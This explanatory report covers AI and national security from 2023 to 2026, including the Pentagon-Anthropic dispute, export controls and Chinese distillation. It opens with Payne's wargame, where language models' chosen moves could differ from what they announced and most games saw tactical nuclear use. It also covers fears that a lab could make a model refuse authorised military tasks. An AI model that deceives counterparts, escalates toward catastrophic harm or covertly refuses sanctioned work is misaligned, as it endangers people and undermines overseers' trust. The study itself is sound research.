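The most informative later experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

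At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The deadline result suggests that a game's rules can change its outcome, so OpenAI's game could have ended peacefully without settling Belcher's question. Payne's study has limits too. It is small, it had no human players for comparison, and the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win. It supports Mulligan's own advice to test models thoroughly before using them in war, but it does not show that an AI adviser would push a real president towards nuclear war.

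### ChatGPT Agent and biological risk

Mulligan began the panel by saying that OpenAI would release ChatGPT Agent that day, perhaps while she was on stage. She gave the example of using it to produce a morning report on the people in a user's calendar.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry in its system card, the safety document published with the product. It was the first OpenAI product to get this rating, which is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the rating as a precaution and added safeguards, including filters and monitoring for dangerous requests. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May with Claude Opus 4. In September, DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) mentioned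 both companies' new safeguards.

Nobody on the panel mentioned biological weapons. OpenAI was not hiding the rating, and Collins or the audience could have asked about it. But Mulligan brought up the product herself and later, unprompted, named what she saw as the biggest risk from AI. An audience of security officials would probably have wanted to know that OpenAI was taking precautions against biological misuse of the product it was releasing that day.

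### Google on China and catastrophic misuse

Walker did discuss these weapons the next day, when he appeared with David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and Anja Manuel, the forum's director. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), Manuel expected Chinese language models to catch up with American ones that year. Walker called the race "neck and neck" and said the American lead had shrunk from years to months.

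He supported this with a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in which the United States led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in 2003 and China now leads in 57. The institute ranks countries by their share of highly cited research papers, so the study is better evidence of China's scientific strength than of who has the best products. Like Chhabra, Walker thought inventing a technology first was not enough. He cited a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that great powers rise by spreading new technology through their own economies.

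The moderator, Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, had asked Google's AI assistant to write a question for Walker about how Google balanced its commercial interests against preventing catastrophic misuse. Walker said that agents could be dangerous in areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He said Google built guardrails into its models, had its own staff attack them, and shared research with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. He admitted that nobody would be perfect.

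Kelly pressed him to name a product that Google had abandoned because it was too risky. He recalled a system for recognising speech at a distance, which could have helped with surveillance. Google published only the part that worked at close range, for people with hearing problems. This shows some restraint, but the example was several years old and was unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Kelly did not ask about Google's decision that February to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

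Petraeus expected software to pilot most drones in future. The human in the loop would first become a human "on the loop", setting the machine's mission and criteria, and might later have little role even in that. Ukraine's commander had told him that Ukrainian forces used almost 7,000 drones in a single day, and people cannot closely supervise that many. Walker did not object or say whether Google would supply such systems. When Petraeus asked him about the pace of progress, he talked about whether a model could have discovered relativity. He later called alignment research extremely important, both for getting a model to order one pizza instead of ten and for keeping it from "doing grievous harm".

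### Anduril on buying weapons in large numbers

Chris Brose of Anduril made much the same argument every year from 2023 to 2025. He said the Pentagon should keep its submarines and bombers and add large numbers of cheap, autonomous weapons that it could lose and quickly replace.

In July 2023, on a panel with two Pentagon officials, Brose complained that much military innovation had been "theater". He said a commander might get three promising drones when he needed a thousand, according to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript. He thought people were overthinking the problem and that the government should simply buy such weapons in large lots. A year later, in the forum's *The Future of Military Power* (2024), he stressed adaptability and mass production. He said that a new technology might work for only a few weeks before the enemy countered it, and that Ukraine had fired a decade's worth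 of some American missiles within months. He expected each soldier to supervise many more machines.

In *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025), the first of his two panels at the Aspen Security Forum that year, Brose estimated that about 2% of the defence budget would be enough to make the change. That is $17 billion a year, based on the $850 billion budget he had cited a year earlier. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had about $1 billion.

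The next day, in the Aspen Security Forum's *A New Playbook* (2025), he said the Pentagon already had the money and legal powers it needed and lacked only leadership. He thought American forces were ready to fight a war in the Pacific immediately, but was less sure they were ready for one that lasted a month or longer. He also described a robotic submarine the size of a school bus, which Anduril had developed with Australia because the company saw no way to do so with the US Navy. Australia ordered a fleet of the submarines that September.

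The Pentagon's main attempt at what Brose wanted was its Replicator programme, announced a month after his 2023 panel. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. The shortfall fits his complaint about scale, but it also suggests that leadership and a deadline may not be enough.

Jim Sciutto of CNN asked Brose whether anyone was overseeing such fast-moving technology. Brose said that oversight was "alive and well" and that the military already had legal, ethical and testing rules flexible enough for autonomous weapons. He worried that the government was moving too slowly. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, which supports his point about the rules. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, leaving fewer people to apply them.

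In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise that spring. It also reported that Ukrainian troops had stopped using one of the company's attack drones in 2024 because it crashed or missed its targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. Brose had similarly warned in 2023 that new drones would at first "fall out of the sky". This approach is reasonable if the failures come before the military buys thousands of the weapons, so independent testing becomes more important as purchases speed up.

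Brose returned on 16 July 2026 for a panel on the future of NATO with a German defence official and Christopher Cavoli, NATO's former commander in Europe. The forum's page for the session lists the speakers but has no transcript.

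## 2026: competition with China and government power over AI companies

At Aspen in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the government to adopt AI faster. Over the next year the government took much more interest in their models, though not always in the way they had hoped. The Pentagon demanded wider rights to use Anthropic's models and banned them when the company refused. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on examining models before release, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its models. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. When Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra returned to Aspen that July, the company was suing the Pentagon in two courts.

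### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

The fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

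Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also thought that AI made some kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people.

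Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does.

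The Pentagon had a reasonable point, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know that a system will not refuse an order halfway through an operation. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The department's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a human in the loop, and the department can rewrite the policy.

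On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national security requires. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

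A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could enable spying or sabotage. ThinkTankWeekly's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (2026) summarises a Council on Foreign Relations article pointing out that these powers were meant for foreign adversaries' companies such as Huawei. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the move was nearly complete.

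### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had refused. The company said it had still kept three limits: its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

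Critics objected that the published wording mostly restated existing law. The clause on weapons, for instance, applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The timing also looked bad, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had rushed. Within days OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

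At Aspen in 2025, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan had named surveillance and the removal of humans from critical decisions as things the company was not doing "right now". The 2026 agreement included both limits, which was more than she had promised, but the limit on weapons now depended on laws and policies that the government could change. She had also advised the Pentagon not to start with the battlefield. During the war with Iran, the military confirmed it was using advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions.

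OpenAI may still have been better able than Anthropic to enforce its limits, because it kept control of the safety filters. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, OpenAI's right to end its contract gave it effectively the same leverage as Anthropic. If so, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for leverage that it accepted in OpenAI's case.

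### The two court rulings

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no legal basis for the designation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and was still discussing uses for the company's new model, Mythos. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

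On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

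The two rulings disagree less about the technical facts than they seem to. As Lin stressed, Anthropic has no access to a copy of Claude that is already running on a classified network. But it trains every new version, so it could make the next one refuse certain work. The Pentagon depends on OpenAI, Google and any other lab in the same way. There is little sign that Anthropic would do this secretly, since it stated its two limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon leave. This dependence seems a good reason for the Pentagon to want several suppliers, but it does not seem to justify treating Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

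The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling struck down the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

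### Early access and export controls

Trump's June order called for a voluntary framework, explicitly not a licensing requirement, under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. This is close to what Mulligan had asked for in 2025, when she complained that officials saw new models only if somebody at a lab decided to brief them. A month is useful because outside testers have sometimes had only days.

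On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company had to withdraw both until 1 July, two weeks before the forum. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit, this was the first time the government had applied export controls to a frontier model itself and not just to the chips it runs on. A Biden-era rule would have covered the weights of some models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. American export rules can also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a lab with foreign customers and staff cannot always comply just by blocking users abroad.

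Analysts at FDD, a Washington think tank, described both the controls and the order as part of a shift in White House attention towards the cyber risks of AI. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system.

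That description seems fair, though it rests on only a few cases. Mulligan had not asked for officials to have the power to take a model off the market. Once officials have used that power, a lab may not feel free to decline a voluntary test. Still, there is a good argument for some such power, because testing achieves little if nobody can act on an alarming result.

But licensing usually comes with published standards and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose how the new system worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The models may have been dangerous enough to justify the June action, but the government was also in court against their maker, and without that information outsiders cannot check how much the court case influenced the decision.

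### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty means a country's control over the data and digital systems it depends on. In April, The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, described it as the ability to protect national security with digital tools without relying on another country. In May, The National (2026) used a narrower sense, in which domestic law, rather than foreign cloud providers, governs sensitive systems such as those for health care, finance and defence. Eric Leandri, who runs an Emirati AI infrastructure company, told the paper that about 30 per cent of the company's work needed this protection.

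Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs, spoke at Aspen on 15 July alongside Nicholas Burns, the former German minister Wolfgang Schmidt and Kaupo Rosin, the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service. According to the Aspen Security Forum's account of the day, *2026 ASF* (2026), she said governments and citizens were asking more questions about what technology meant for safety, jobs and opportunity. She saw these concerns converging in "a looking inward, a little bit of a retreat to some isolation".

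Microsoft has a commercial interest in this question because it sells cloud services to governments that may now prefer a domestic supplier. Those governments' worries are also more reasonable than "isolation" suggests. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models a year later showed that Washington could also interrupt a service without warning. Burns said in Russia Matters' *Nicholas Burns at Aspen Security Forum* (2026) that the United States should compete over technology together with its NATO and Asian allies, and that "we have to trust each other."

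Talal Al Kaissi discussed the matter from a buyer's perspective the next day, in a half-hour session with Timothy Haugh, a former director of the National Security Agency. Al Kaissi is head of global affairs at G42, the Emirati AI company, and runs its cloud business, Core42. According to the Aspen Security Forum's recap of that day, *2026 ASF* (2026), he compared the AI race to a sport that takes both offence and defence. He said a country that relied only on export controls would be playing defence and would not win. Offence, in his comparison, meant diffusion, which he said had to be responsible and come with "the right safeguards and controls". The recap does not quote Haugh, but it lists the session's subjects as data centre resilience, election security and competition for advanced chips.

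G42 depends on American chips, so Al Kaissi was arguing for his company's supply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to Just Security. On 10 July 2026, six days before Al Kaissi spoke, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced and welcomed Washington's decision to raise the Emirates' export status to A5, a group made up mostly of close American allies (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2026). Core42 said the change would strengthen AI security, according to a headline from The National in the Aspen Security Forum's newsletter.

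His argument is still serious, because a country that cannot buy American systems may buy Chinese ones, and sales give Washington a chance to set security conditions. But the buyer gains only partial independence, since G42 still needs American approval for its next chips. Keeping data at home protects it from foreign courts, but data centres in the Gulf can still be attacked, as when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's in March 2026.

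### The panel on AI and safety

Anne Neuberger of the venture capital firm a16z and Robin Colwell, Intel's head of government affairs, spoke on 16 July with David van Weel, the Dutch justice minister, and Amber Miller, president of the Hewlett Foundation. Mary Louise Kelly of NPR moderated. They discussed topics including quantum computers, code-breaking and cyberattacks that use AI. The forum's recap quotes only van Weel, and the session page, *What's Next* (Aspen Security Forum, 2026), lists the speakers but has no transcript.

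Van Weel thought that AI had become "one of the most hated technologies" before people had begun to use it. He said the Netherlands was behind in adopting it, partly because of frightening talk and early regulation. Official statistics give this claim limited support. About 23 per cent of Dutch firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, compared with about 13 per cent across the European Union, where much the same rules applied. The Netherlands may still be behind the United States, or behind in using AI in its public services.

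### China and the copying of American models

On 15 July, Chhabra joined Burns, Elizabeth Economy of the Hoover Institution and Robert Thomson, chief executive of News Corp, on a panel called "The China Challenge". They discussed Taiwan, the race to lead in AI and the meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping. The recap quotes Economy but not Chhabra. She said the administration had stopped competing with China over political systems but was still competing over technology, economics and security. A year earlier, Chhabra had described three contests with China: building the best models, spreading them abroad and adopting them at home.

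On 8 September, eight weeks after the panel, three American security agencies made an accusation that bears on the first two of these contests. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The resulting imitation may be worse than the original. Unlike the theft that Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency had warned about at Aspen in 2023, distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so guarding them does not prevent it.

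Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it competes with these firms and favours tighter controls on chip exports, but it also has the logs of those exchanges.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They have a point, since American labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The objection is to doing it without permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. If Anthropic is right that fraudulent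 accounts were used, that is also harder to defend than the technique.

How much China gained from distillation is less clear. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because China also has many skilled researchers and plentiful electricity, and distillation cannot produce a model better than the best that already exists. If distillation were the main cause, blocking it would protect the American lead in building models, but it could make it harder to spread them abroad. Each new foreign market brings a lab more customers, but the added accounts also make it easier for anyone copying its models to hide.
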